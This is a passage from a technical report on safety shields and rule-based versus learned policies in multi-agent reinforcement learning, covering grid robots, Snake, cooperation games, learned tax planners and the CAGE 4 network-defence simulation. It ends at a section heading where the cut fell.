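The third was the task with doors and pressure plates described earlier. Adalat and colleagues replaced the full requirement with a stricter one that never let the runner enter or pass a door. Because the goal lay beyond the doors, the runner could not have reached it under this shield, however long it trained. A contract-based shield that lets the runner through has an obvious advantage here, but that advantage is weak evidence of how well the agents learned.

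The contract-based shields produced higher rewards than ordinary decentralised shields in the tasks where the latter worked. These rewards approached those of a team with a central shield and a central policy, which Adalat and colleagues treat as an upper reference point. They report the rewards only as curves, and three runs per method leave considerable uncertainty about the size of the differences. The selection algorithm also had little to choose from, because the warehouse library contained no contracts stricter than the overall requirement and the other libraries contained only one or two.

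Some of the violations in these benchmarks were closer to task failures than to physical harm. In a foraging task, two agents had to lift an item together, and it counted as a violation if one tried alone. In the railway task, the violation was a deadlock between two trains. Preventing these events helps agents complete the task, so the results may not carry over to safety requirements that conflict with the task.

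In all these studies of synthesised shields, researchers could build the shield's model from the simulator's known rules, so a test without violations confirms that the shield works as designed, but not that it would prevent accidents in a real warehouse whose behaviour the designers know less well. Researchers can still use exact models to measure how many violations a particular learner would cause without the shield and how much the shield lowers return. Both figures depend on the size of the world and the number of agents, since shields intervene more when agents often meet in narrow spaces.

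### What a random policy under a shield reveals

A shielded team can perform well even if its policies have learned very little. Researchers can check for this by letting the agents choose at random among the actions that the shield allows. Comparing three results then gives a rough division of the credit:

- The difference between random agents with and without the shield is the shield's own contribution.
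- The difference between trained and random agents under the same shield is what learning added.

Yang and Yoshida included these baselines in their 2026 study of local shields. In the four-by-four grid described at the start, the permissive shield alone raised the success rate of two randomly moving robots by 65.6 percentage points, and perfect policies could have added only another 7.1.

The strict shield also left little to learn, but in this case because it often held the robots in place. On a three-by-three grid with two robots, policies trained under this shield reached their targets only slightly more often than random ones. Adding the shield to a policy that had learned without one gave a similar result. None of these policies had any collisions, so collision counts alone would not have shown how little they achieved.

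In a harder setting, with three robots on the four-by-four grid and each able to see two cells around it, random movement succeeded in 3.1% of runs without a shield and 53.3% with the permissive one. Trained policies could have raised the shielded success rate by up to 46.7 points, more than was possible on the smaller grid with two robots. But Yang and Yoshida trained policies only on that smaller grid, so their study does not show how much of this improvement learning could achieve.

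The strict shield did worse than no shield in this harder setting. With it, robots acting at random reached their targets in only 0.9% of runs. The shield gave them more time by preventing collisions, but rarely left them free to use it.

In the column of cars, random driving under the shields had a cost of 71,871, an average gap of about 80 metres. A single policy trained to control all nine cars did only marginally better, so it had learned almost nothing useful. Cascading learning reduced the cost by 63% under the same shields. All three were equally safe, and without the random baseline the single policy might have seemed a modest success.

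A random policy can also do well because the task is easy. In a small grid, robots that wander without colliding will often reach their targets by chance, but this would be much less likely in a large warehouse. In an earlier example, by contrast, the shields chose every move for two blind robots, so trained and random policies would perform identically and the shields would in effect be a rule-based policy.

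### When designers remove the shield

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested what agents learn about safety while a shield protects them. A single learner played a two-player game of Snake against an already trained opponent. Each snake tried to collect its apples first or to cut the other off. The shield estimated each action's risk of causing a collision within the next few moves and blocked actions above a risk threshold. If every action was too risky, it allowed the safest.

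One deep Q-learning agent trained without a shield and three trained with one. Two of the shielded agents lost 100 points for every action that the shield blocked. After 270,000 training steps, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a shield that blocked actions with a risk above 1%.

| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
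| Shield, 1% threshold | 698 | 906 |
| Shield, 1% threshold, with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Shield, 50% threshold, with penalties | 741 | 925 |

During training, all three shielded agents earned more reward than the unshielded one. Once the shield was off, they won fewer games and had more collisions. The table gives one result per training method, so it does not show how much results would vary if training were repeated. But an agent trained under a different reward scheme on another map showed the same overall pattern.

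A shielded learner never experiences the consequences of a blocked action. Suppose a warehouse robot has learned that entering an aisle usually earns 8 points. One aisle ends in a stairwell, so the shield always blocks the robot from entering it. Because the robot never falls, nothing lowers its estimate for that aisle, and its neural network may generalize from the other aisles and estimate about 8 points for this one too. The error is harmless while the shield is on, but if the shield is removed, the robot may drive down the stairs. A robot trained without a shield would have fallen during training and could have learned from it.

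One remedy is to penalise the agent for blocked actions, so that it gets negative feedback without an accident. In Snake, at the 1% threshold, this raised the shield-trained agent's wins from 698 to 776 when it played without the shield, but the agent trained without a shield won 870. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties came too early to teach the agent what was dangerous. The shield penalised moves that might lead to a collision several steps later, whereas the unshielded agent was penalised for the collision itself.

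Penalties worked better in *CBF-RL* (2025), where a simulated robot had to reach a goal among obstacles. The safety filter used a control barrier function, a formula that limits how quickly the robot may approach danger. Policies trained with the filter alone did well while it was active and much worse without it. In one test example, a policy trained with both the filter and a safety reward reached the goal without the filter, while policies trained by the other methods failed. The results may differ from those in Snake because avoiding an obstacle is much easier to learn than predicting an opponent's next moves.

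Designers can also withdraw the shield gradually. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) reports that single agents can learn to imitate a shield as it is phased out, and then remain safe without it. This is useful when a shield is overly cautious. The paper recommends it when a violation would be unfortunate but not dangerous, since an agent without a shield has no guarantee of safety. In a team, withdrawing one agent's shield would also change the behaviour its teammates have adapted to.

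Könighofer and colleagues conclude that leaving the shield on is the safest option. With the shield active, each of the four Snake agents won between 906 and 925 games, and chance could easily account for differences of that size. Even the agent that had never trained with the shield did as well as the others. This agrees with Yang and Yoshida's result that adding the permissive shield after training worked as well as training under it.

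*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) gives theoretical support for keeping the shield. It shows that a single agent that trains and operates with the same sufficiently permissive filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety requirement in mind. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a study of competing robots, also calls using the same filter in training and operation critical, because the policy learns to avoid unnecessary corrections.

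Making the filter permissive enough is harder in a team. Suppose separate masks at the warehouse crossing give robot A the right of way, but robot B carries urgent goods and should go first. Training under those masks then cannot produce the best safe policy.

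## Experiments in games where the agents' interests conflict

A shield that prevents every collision can still leave all the agents badly off. At the warehouse crossing, two robots that wait until time runs out break no rule and lose 20 points each. Either robot could improve that result by going, but in some games no agent can improve a bad outcome alone, so capable learners can settle on it. Experiments with such games show that a rule can move the group to a better outcome, though in the simplest games it does so by determining the agents' actions.

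### Two stable outcomes

In the *stag hunt*, two hunters each choose between a stag, which takes two to catch, and a hare, which one can catch alone. *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chatterji and Acar, 2024) uses a version that pays each hunter 5 for a shared stag and 2 if both hunt hares. The other payoffs below follow from the equilibrium the paper reports. Hunter A's payoff comes first.

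| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts stag | 5, 5 | −1, 3 |
| A hunts hare | 3, −1 | 2, 2 |

If both hunt stag, a hunter who switches to hare lowers their own reward from 5 to 3, and if both hunt hares, switching to stag lowers it from 2 to −1. Both outcomes are therefore stable, although hunting stag together gives each hunter two and a half times the reward of hunting hares together.

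If B hunts stag with probability *p*, A can expect 6*p* − 1 from hunting stag and *p* + 2 from hunting hare. Stag is the better choice only if *p* is above 0.6. Early in training, when B acts at random, *p* is 0.5, so A earns an average of 2 from stag and 2.5 from hare. Each hunter then learns to prefer hares, which makes stag even less attractive to the other.

A collision shield would not change this, because none of the four outcomes involves a collision. A shield against losses could lead to a worse outcome. Hunting stag risks a loss unless the partner also hunts stag, so separate masks that assume nothing about the partner would forbid it and leave both hunters with the poorer outcome. A rule against hunting hares would lead both to the better outcome.

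### How probabilistic logic shields work

Chatterji and Acar tested such rules with *probabilistic logic shields*, which Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, had introduced for single agents. These shields usually make unsafe actions less likely instead of blocking them:

1. The designer writes rules, which can include probabilities. For example, accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Sensors supply the probability of each relevant fact, such as 0.8 for an obstacle ahead.
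2. The shield calculates how likely each action is to be safe. For accelerating, this is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.28.
3. The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each action by that action's safety, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

If π is the original policy, the shielded policy π⁺ is

π⁺(*a* | *s*) = π(*a* | *s*) × P(safe | *s*, *a*) ÷ P<sub>π</sub>(safe | *s*),

where P<sub>π</sub>(safe | *s*) is the average safety of the original policy's actions. In the driving example of Yang and colleagues, there is also an obstacle on the left with probability 0.2 and one on the right with probability 0.5. If steering towards an obstacle always causes a crash, the shield has the following effect.

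| Action | Original probability | Probability of being safe | Shielded probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Accelerate | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Brake | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Steer left | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Steer right | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

The shield raises the chance of a safe action from 52% to 68%. Yang and colleagues prove that it never lowers this chance, because it moves probability towards actions that are safer than average. But the car still accelerates about a quarter of the time, so the guarantee is much weaker than a synthesised shield's. If every safety probability is 0 or 1, the shield blocks unsafe actions completely, and if only one action is safe, the shield always selects it.

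During training, an agent can use the shield's calculations to learn how safe every available action is, including those it did not take. In three single-agent games with slightly unreliable sensors, this method had 51.3% fewer violations than PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and 24.5% fewer than a shield that rejected unsafe actions outright. Its returns were slightly higher. In a racing game, the agent committed 18% more violations with the rejecting shield than without a shield, even with perfect sensors, because the shield's rules ignored the car's inertia.

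Looking further ahead can help, but computation time rises quickly. In a version of Pacman, extending the lookahead from one step to three reduced violations by about 30%. With four steps, evaluating the rules took 27 seconds. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) adds that rules covering several steps may be cumbersome to write.

### Four games with shielded learners

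Chatterji and Acar give each agent its own shield and prove that the team is at least as safe, by each agent's own rules, as it would be without shields. This guarantee does not imply higher welfare unless the rules favour it. They usually used independent PPO, in which each agent trains separately, as the baseline, and averaged results over five runs.

In the stag hunt, unshielded agents almost always hunted hares and earned 1.99 per round. A shield that classed hunting hares as unsafe raised this to 5.00, and the agents complied fully. Another shield was meant to make agents hunt stag 60% of the time, which is also an equilibrium, but an unstable one. Those agents hunted stag 58% of the time and earned 2.63 in evaluation, so a shield can also lead agents to an outcome only slightly better than having no shield.

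The published formulas do not explain how this second shield worked. The shield rates each action's danger by how far the agent's past use of that action differs from the target. With only two actions, these differences are always equal in size. If the target is 60% stag and an agent has hunted stag 50% of the time, stag is 10 points below its target and hare is 10 points above. Both actions therefore get the same safety value, and multiplying their probabilities by it leaves the policy unchanged.

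In Centipede, two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or continue, which adds 2 points to a pot. The player who stops gets half the pot plus 1, and the other gets half minus 1. If nobody stops, they share the final pot equally. A player who expects the other to stop next does better by stopping first. Unshielded agents earned between 30 and 43 on average, depending on the learning algorithm, with large differences between runs. Agents whose shields forbade stopping always earned the full 100.5.

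In the public goods game, two agents each decide whether to put their coins in a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by a number *f*, which varies from round to round, and divides it equally. Contributing raises the group's total if *f* is above 1, but benefits the contributor only if *f* is above 2. The shield favoured contributing when its running estimate of the average *f* was at least 1. Shielded agents cooperated more consistently and generally earned at least as much as unshielded ones. But when *f* averaged 0.5, they earned slightly less, because they followed the average and missed occasional rounds in which contributing would have been profitable.

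In a stag hunt, two agents moved around a five-by-five grid for 200 steps. Each agent earned 10 points when they caught a stag together, lost 2 for attempting it alone, and earned 2 for harvesting a plant. A weak shield had agents attack only when both were beside the stag. A strong shield also had them approach the stag and wait there for the other agent.

| Shield | Stags caught | Failed solo hunts | Plants harvested | Return | Rule compliance |
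|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 5.5 | 18.7 | 16.1 | – |
| Weak | 12.8 | 14.3 | 18.7 | 79.8 | 0.96 |
| Strong | 77.3 | 11.1 | 11.3 | 393.1 | 0.95 |

Agents complied almost equally with the two shields, but their return was nearly five times as high under the strong one. Each compliance score measures only how well agents followed that shield's own rules, so a high score is little evidence of how well they did in the game. The number of failed hunts would also be a misleading measure of performance, because the unshielded agents had the fewest failed hunts but the lowest return.

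### When only some agents have shields

Chatterji and Acar used a five-player public goods game and varied the number of shielded agents from none to all five. The shield always made an agent contribute. They report rewards averaged over the whole group, but the rewards of unshielded agents can be calculated from the payoffs. If each agent has one coin, the multiplier *f* is 2.5 and only shielded agents contribute, then each contribution costs the contributor 1 coin and pays 0.5 to every agent, including the contributor. Each unshielded agent would therefore end up with one coin more than each shielded agent.

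| Shielded agents | Payoff of each shielded agent | Payoff of each unshielded agent | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 11.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | – | 12.5 |

Unshielded agents do better with each additional agent that has a shield. If only one agent has a shield, it does worse than if nobody had one. When four agents have shields, each does better than if nobody had one, but would do better still without its own. If agents could choose, they might therefore all refuse a shield.

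In the two-player stag hunt, a hunter whose shielded partner always hunts stag has an incentive to cooperate, because it earns 5 by joining in and 3 by hunting hares. Either is more than the 2 it would earn if neither player had a shield. The shielded partner loses a point per round until the other joins in. In a five-agent version of the grid game, the number of stags caught rose with the number of shielded agents.

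Unshielded agents can also lose rewards. In some experiments, all agents shared the same neural networks, so training the shielded agents also changed how the unshielded ones behaved. Cooperation spread furthest in these groups. Chatterji and Acar found that unshielded agents became more cooperative even when *f* averaged 0.5, so that contributing usually wasted coins, and that this lowered their own rewards.

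### Filtering out random opponents

*SLICR* (Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) uses "shield" to mean a trained classifier that recognises opponents acting at random and excludes experience with them from training. Unlike the shields discussed elsewhere in this report, it does not block actions.

The classifier was tested in a predator-prey game where the prey learned to touch exactly one of three predators at a time. These contacts were the goal, not violations. When half of the opponents' strategies in training were random, the classifier increased the number of contacts by about 100 on average and by up to 250 at some points in training. The gains were smaller when 20% to 40% were random. The average gain of 100 is modest, since the full method reached a median of 2,765 contacts in a separate test of the same game.

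The result suggests that erratic opponents can disrupt learning and that ignoring them can help, but it does not show that an agent is safe when it meets one. A fixed shield designed for the worst case would still protect the agent in that situation, whereas with this classifier the agent gets less practice against erratic behaviour.

### Learned taxes against a formula

In the games above, a rule constrains the learners, but older work compares a fixed rule with a learned policy for setting taxes to maximise welfare. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) simulated an economy in which agents gathered materials, traded and built houses. A learned planner set income tax rates each year while the agents learned to respond, and each agent received an equal share of the revenue.

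The rule-based alternative was a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez:

tax rate on additional income = (1 − *G*) ÷ (1 − *G* + *a* × *e*).

*G* is the weight society gives to people above a certain income, *a* describes how incomes are distributed at the top, and the elasticity *e* measures how strongly people reduce their income in response to taxes. If *G* is 0.2 and *a* is 2, the formula gives a rate of 31% for an elasticity of 0.87 and 12% for an elasticity of 3.

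Regression on data from the simulation gave an elasticity of about 0.87, but a value of about 3 produced the highest welfare. Zheng, Trott and colleagues used the best-performing value in the tax formula, which made the comparison fairer to the formula. In a simple economy where each agent made one decision, the learned taxes and the formula did equally well. In the larger simulation, the learned taxes did better on both welfare measures.

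| Number of agents | Gain in income-weighted utility | Gain in equality × productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 12% |
| 10 | 2% | 8.6% |

The formula assumes that people respond to taxes independently. In the simulation, the top earner bought fewer materials when its taxes rose, which lowered the incomes of the poorer agents who sold them. The planner could learn to account for this effect.

The rankings also depended on the welfare measure. The formula always scored higher than a version of US federal taxes when measured by income-weighted utility, but often scored lower when measured by equality times productivity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the results assume people take only the actions available in the simulation. An earlier paper on the system, also called *The AI Economist* (2020), included experiments with human participants, in which learned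 taxes balanced equality and productivity about as well as the formula and scored higher on income-weighted welfare.

In *Large Legislative Models* (2024), Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues replaced everything the AI Economist's planner observed about the economy with constant values, and its performance did not change. This suggests that the best tax rates in that simulation could be fixed in advance. The original experiment therefore compared two ways of finding a fixed schedule, by trial and error or by formula, more than it compared adaptive taxes with fixed ones. In two of three other simulated social dilemmas, a simple search that mostly repeated its best choice so far matched or beat the AI Economist's method.

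Researchers have since used language models as tax planners. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports a better social outcome than the formula. The abstract of *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) also reports higher welfare than the formula, but its introduction describes welfare as similar to that of an optimal version of the formula. These studies used different simulated economies, so they do not replicate the original percentages.

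### Whether the designer deserves the credit

A rule strong enough to raise welfare may already contain the solution, in which case the improvement is due to the rule's designer and not to learning. This is true of the successful shields in the two-player stag hunt and Centipede. Agents in these games have two actions and the shields forbid one of them, so agents choosing at random with the shield in place would earn exactly as much as the trained ones.

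The role of learning is less clear in the grid game. The strong shield's rules amount to a plan for catching a stag. The weak shield covers only the last move, so the agents had to reach the stag by themselves, and learning may explain part of the rise in return from 16 to 80. But on such a small grid, two agents could also meet there by chance. Results for random agents under each shield would help settle the question, but Chatterji and Acar do not report them.

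A designer can also encourage cooperation without dictating which action agents take. If each hunter in the two-player stag hunt received the sum of both payoffs and had a partner who acted at random, hunting stag would earn an average of 6 and hunting hares 3, so new learners would tend towards stag. Comparing shielded agents with learners that share rewards would be a harder test of the shield than comparing them with selfish learners.

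A fixed rule works from the first step, so a designer who already knows the best action may not care whether the rule or the agents' learning produces the result. But the designer can be wrong, as in the public goods game, where the rule that always made agents contribute lowered the average reward when *f* averaged 0.5. The tax experiments needed less prior knowledge, because researchers chose the welfare measure and used training to find the tax rates. If those rates can stay fixed, a designer can learn them in simulation and then apply them as a rule without the learner.

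## Hand-written and learned defenders of computer networks

The CAGE 4 simulation of network defence comes from a public competition, CAGE Challenge 4, in which rule-based policies competed with learned ones. Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues (2025) explain in *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* that the organisers designed the challenge specifically to test multi-agent reinforcement learning. Hand-written programs nevertheless took the first four places. A later learned defender came close to the winning score. Another hand-written program did worse than a defender that did nothing.

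### Five defenders and a scripted attacker

TTCP, a defence research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, released the challenge in February 2024 and accepted entries until May. The simulated network supports a military base and consists of four smaller networks connected through the internet. Two of them each have a restricted zone and an operational zone, with one defending agent per zone. A fifth agent defends all three zones of the headquarters network. No agent defends the contractor network, where the attacker starts with one machine and always keeps a foothold. Each zone has one to six servers and three to ten user machines, and the numbers vary between episodes.

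An episode lasts 500 steps. The attacker looks for machines, breaks into them, takes full control and then disrupts their services. A script picks each move with fixed probabilities that depend on how far the attack on a machine has progressed. The attacker can also get in when a user opens a phishing email. The defenders see alerts, some of them false, and choose from a short list of actions.

| Action | Steps | Effect | Drawback |
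|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 1 | Reports alerts (also runs automatically) | Misses some attacks and reports some harmless activity |
| Analyse | 2 | Searches one machine for malicious files | Removes nothing |
| Deploy decoy | 2 | Sets up a fake service that raises an alert when attacked | Works only if the attacker tries it |
| Remove | 3 | Stops processes that monitoring has flagged | Depends on what monitoring found |
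| Restore | 5 | Resets a machine to a known good state | Users cannot work on the machine in the meantime |
| Block or allow traffic | 1 | Closes or opens a connection between zones | Blocking can cut users off from services |

An agent cannot cancel an action or start another until the current one is finished.

The team starts at 0 and can only lose points. It loses them when users cannot work or reach a service, and when the attacker disrupts one. Most penalties are between 1 and 5 points, but some rise to 10 in an operational zone while its mission is active. If the defenders restore a machine there and its user tries to work in each of the five steps, the team loses 50 points. The simulator also deducts one point for every Restore, which the published reward tables omit. A defender's score is its average over 100 episodes, and scores closer to zero are better.

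### What the winning rules did

Silva (2026), in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, quotes the organisers' results as −113 for the best rule-based entry and −193 for the best learned one. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes that learned entry, now known as KEEP, which came fifth overall. KEEP represents the network as a graph and ties each action to a machine or a connection, so the same policy can handle networks of different sizes.

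The table adds H-MARL Expert, a learned defender that appeared after the competition, and three entries from the PUNCH Cyber team. The score for doing nothing comes from *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026).

| Defender | Type | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Competition winner | Rules | −113 |
| H-MARL Expert | Learned | −129.5 |
| PUNCH Cyber, version 1 | Rules | −142.7 |
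| PUNCH Cyber, version 2 | Rules | −167.3 |
| KEEP | Learned | −193.7 |
| PUNCH Cyber, learned entry | Learned | −1,113.1 |
| Doing nothing | – | −6,593 |

According to Silva, the best rule-based entries sent only valid actions, filtered the alerts, used Restore and Remove selectively, and adjusted the firewalls to the phase of the mission. Adjusting the firewalls works because the communication plan disconnects operational zone A from all other zones while the mission there is active, and users do not attempt connections that the plan rules out. Defenders can therefore close the firewall around the most valuable machines without penalty, which keeps out an attacker who is elsewhere in the network. A programmer can read this in the instructions, whereas a learner has to discover it from penalties that may arrive many steps later.

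Simple rules can also work well. PUNCH Cyber's *PUNCH CAGE 4 Agent Submissions* contains the program that came third. Each agent analyses its machines in a fixed order and restores any machine with a file whose density is above 0.9, which the program treats as a sign of infection. The standard observation leaves out the results of the analysis, so the team added them.

That addition gave PUNCH Cyber's rules an advantage over any entry that used the standard observation. But the team also trained a policy with PPO and gave it the same information, and it lost nearly eight times as many points as the rules. This is a fairer comparison than most, though it involves only one learned policy, and KEEP shows that learning could do much better. Implementation details also affected the rules' scores. The two rule-based versions ran the same loop but received the analysis results in different ways,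 and they scored almost 25 points apart.

H-MARL Expert narrowed the gap by using separate policies for tasks such as investigating and recovering machines, with a master policy that chooses between them. Rice and colleagues reran the released versions of both leading learned defenders and obtained −131.3 for H-MARL Expert and −191.3 for KEEP, close to the published scores. Their 95% interval for H-MARL Expert runs from −140.6 to −122.1, so the competition winner still appears to be slightly ahead of it.

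### A rule that did worse than doing nothing

In June 2026, Silva tested a much cruder rule-based policy in the same simulator. It monitors by default, restores a machine whenever there is an alert about a malicious process, and blocks traffic when network alerts persist. It scored −8,124, compared with −6,792 for doing nothing and −5,149 for choosing valid actions at random. Rice and colleagues obtained a score close to Silva's for doing nothing, so the two sets of results are on a similar scale. Silva's rule lost 57 times as many points as PUNCH Cyber's best program, although both rely on Restore.

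One difference is the evidence each program requires before it acts. PUNCH Cyber's program checks a machine for malicious files before restoring it, while Silva's rule takes a machine offline after a single alert. Ordinary user activity triggers a false alert about 1% of the time, which can produce a few hundred false alerts per episode when dozens of users are active over 500 steps. Silva's rule therefore takes working machines offline. The rule also does nothing about intrusions that raise no alert, and the simulator flags an attacker's quiet scans only 25% of the time.

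Silva mainly blames the accumulated penalties for Restores, but the number of Restores cannot be the whole explanation. The rule requested 116 Restores per episode and the random policy requested 426, yet the random policy lost about 3,000 fewer points. Some of the random policy's requests never took effect, because the simulator ignores requests to busy agents. A random policy requests Remove as often as Restore, and carrying out 426 of each would take 3,408 agent-steps, but five agents have only 2,500 in an episode. It still probably restored more machines than the rule did, including some infected machines that had raised no alert.

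Blocked traffic may also have contributed. The rule blocks connections but, as Silva describes it, has no instruction to reopen them. The team can then lose between 1 and 5 points for each user who fails to reach a service, and these losses can continue until the end of the episode. A random policy reopens connections about as often as it closes them. Silva's results do not show how much of the loss came from blocked traffic, unnecessary Restores or missed intrusions.

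*Beyond CAGE* (2022) reports that in the earlier CAGE Challenge 2, which had a single defender, a baseline trained with PPO clearly outperformed a crude rule that used only Restore. Learning would have looked far superior if that had been the only hand-written rule in the comparison. In CAGE 4, rule-based scores range from −113 to −8,124, so a learned policy's advantage or disadvantage depends heavily on which rules it is compared with.

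### Keeping within operating limits

Silva's main question was whether defenders would respect limits that a company's security team might set. Each episode had three budgets:

- at most 50 Restores, to limit downtime
- at most 10 Restores without a visible alert
- at most 20 firewall changes.

Silva chose these numbers to test the methods and recommends that companies set their own. The downtime budget counts requests for Restore, so it only approximates how long machines were offline.

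All eight kinds of learner trained without the budgets exceeded the downtime budget in every episode, with averages between 311 and 430 requests. One of them, MAPPO-GAT, combines MAPPO with a neural network that processes the computer network as a graph.

C-MAPPO-GAT adds constrained training with the Lagrangian method and a fixed fallback, which is a simple kind of shield. Once a budget is used up, the fallback makes an agent do nothing whenever it chooses an action that would draw on that budget.

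A more elaborate version, ACD³-GAT, also includes what is left of each budget in the policy's input and gives extra weight to bad episodes. Before an action takes effect, it uses a formula to estimate how far an infection might spread afterwards, and can replace the action with a safer one.

| Policy | Average score | Restores requested | Episodes over the downtime budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | −6,792 | 0 | 0% |
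| Random | −5,149 | 426.1 | 100% |
| Silva's simple rule | −8,124 | 115.9 | 100% |
| MAPPO-GAT | −3,979 | 355.4 | 100% |
| C-MAPPO-GAT | −6,992 | 15.5 | 0.3% |
| ACD³-GAT | −8,144 | 48.2 | 13.8% |

The results for each of the three learned policies cover 600 episodes from three training runs, so 0.3% is two episodes. Longer runs of 300 episodes gave similar figures, with violation rates of 0.7% for C-MAPPO-GAT and 14.3% for ACD³-GAT.

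Both constrained policies scored worse than doing nothing, which also uses none of the downtime budget. Silva argues that staying within the limits necessarily lowers the score, but on these two measures a security team would do better to switch either defender off. A useful constrained policy would have to score better than doing nothing while keeping its violation rate low.

The fallback itself may have lowered the scores. It counts both opening and closing a connection as firewall changes. If the defenders use up their allowed changes while a connection is closed, they cannot reopen it, and users may be cut off for the rest of the episode.

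#### What came from training and what from the fallback

Silva did not test constrained training or the fallback alone, but the fallback's rules partly show what it would do alone. It updates the remaining budget only after each step, so if the team has used 49 Restores, all five agents can request one in the next step and bring the total to 54. The fallback then blocks every request. If the fallback works as described, it would hold any policy to at most 54 Restores, including MAPPO-GAT, which averaged 355.

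The downtime budget alone cannot explain why C-MAPPO-GAT averaged only 15.5. Constrained training probably made the policy request fewer Restores. The budget for Restores without a visible alert may also have lowered the average, because the fallback blocks such requests after the tenth.

ACD³-GAT probably relied more on the fallback. Its average of 48.2 is so close to the maximum of 54 that most episodes must have ended near the limit. This also explains how a policy can average less than 50 and still break the budget in 13.8% of episodes, since two or more agents can exceed the budget by requesting a Restore at the same moment when it is nearly exhausted. The problem resembles that of the two cars at the junction. A fallback could avoid it by deciding in advance which agent may use the last Restore.

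Silva added a learned screen to a trained ACD³-GAT policy to predict whether each action would lead to a broken budget within the next 100 steps and replace actions with too high a predicted risk. In 100 episodes, violations of the downtime budget fell to 5.0%. But the agents broke the firewall budget in 31.0% of episodes and averaged 105.2 firewall changes per episode against a limit of 20. Since the other episodes had at most 20 changes each, those over the limit averaged at least about 295.

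The published formula suggests a cause. The screen accepts an action only if the total use of every budget, including past use, would stay within its limit. Suppose two agents change the firewall at once and bring the total to 21. From then on, no action passes the test, not even doing nothing. The screen then ranks actions first by predicted downtime risk and then by immediate cost, so it can keep choosing firewall changes. Testing whether an action adds to the excess would avoid this.

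#### How far the result applies to better learners

Every unconstrained learner broke the downtime budget, but these learners were weak. MAPPO-GAT lost about 20 times as many points as KEEP. MAPPO-GAT's main runs lasted 200 episodes, while KEEP's training is meant to run for about 2,000 updates with five episodes in each, or about 10,000 episodes in total.

Better defenders need far fewer Restores. Rice and colleagues counted an average of 77 per episode for KEEP and 37 for H-MARL Expert. KEEP's average would exceed Silva's downtime budget, while H-MARL Expert's would stay below it. Training without an explicit budget does not always lead to hundreds of Restores, but a firm limit would still be useful because an ordinary reward does not guarantee that a policy will stay within one.

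### Changed attackers and unfamiliar networks

A defender trained against one scripted attacker may be unprepared for another. Rice and colleagues tested this by making the attacker faster and more destructive. They raised the probability that it would try to break into a scanned machine from 50% to 80%, and that it would try to take full control after a break-in from 50% to 90%. The new attacker also spent more time disrupting services and often returned to machines it already controlled.

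| Attacker | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | −187 | −136 |
| Faster and more disruptive, and returns to controlled machines | −1,116 | −843 |

Both defenders' losses grew about sixfold. KEEP scored −317 when the attacker used the new probabilities but chose targets at random, as the standard attacker does. Much of the damage therefore came from the new attacker's tendency to return to machines it controlled.

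Part of the increase was unavoidable, because this attacker does more harm with each machine it takes over. Rice and colleagues wrote a rule-based defender that could see which machines the attacker controlled. Their published comparisons imply that it scored about −275 against the destructive attacker. KEEP lost about four times as many points, most of which a defender with perfect information could have avoided. No real defender has such information, and Rice and colleagues did not test the competition's winning rules against this attacker. The learned defenders were therefore fragile, but it is unknown whether hand-written ones would have coped better.

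Further training against the new attacker helped only a little. KEEP had lost more than 900 points when the attacker changed, and three training runs improved it by an average of 72, 109 and 26 points. Against a milder version of the attacker, one run improved KEEP by 70 points and the other two worsened it by 52 and 124.

Silva trained an attacker for 20 updates against each defender, whose policy stayed fixed. At the worst point, MAPPO-GAT's score had fallen by 1,147 points, compared with 476 for C-MAPPO-GAT and 541 for ACD³-GAT. Silva takes this as evidence that the safety measures made the defenders more robust. But the two constrained policies already scored worse than doing nothing against the standard attacker, so they may have had less protection to lose. Testing the same attacker against a defender that does nothing would help settle this. The experiment also used only one trained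 policy of each kind.

Learned defenders seem to cope better with new network layouts than with new attackers. Rice and colleagues found that KEEP's released training code uses a single layout, yet the policy came fifth in a competition where the layout changed in every episode. Its graph representation was designed for such changes. Training on varied layouts may still be better, since in one pair of runs, a policy trained on only one layout was ahead at first but ended 70 points behind a policy trained on new ones.

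Silva's MAPPO-GAT also did about as well on unseen layouts as on familiar ones, with scores of −3,517 and −3,548. C-MAPPO-GAT stayed within its downtime budget on the unseen layouts too. Silva did not test ACD³-GAT on them because the part of its policy that selects targets depends on the layout. These tests changed the number of machines but kept the same kind of network, so they are weak evidence of how a defender would do in a different organisation. *Beyond CAGE* had already tested learned defenders on unfamiliar networks and against an unfamiliar attacker, and Silva cites it as evidence that policies trained with PPO can perform worse under such changes.

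### What protects real networks

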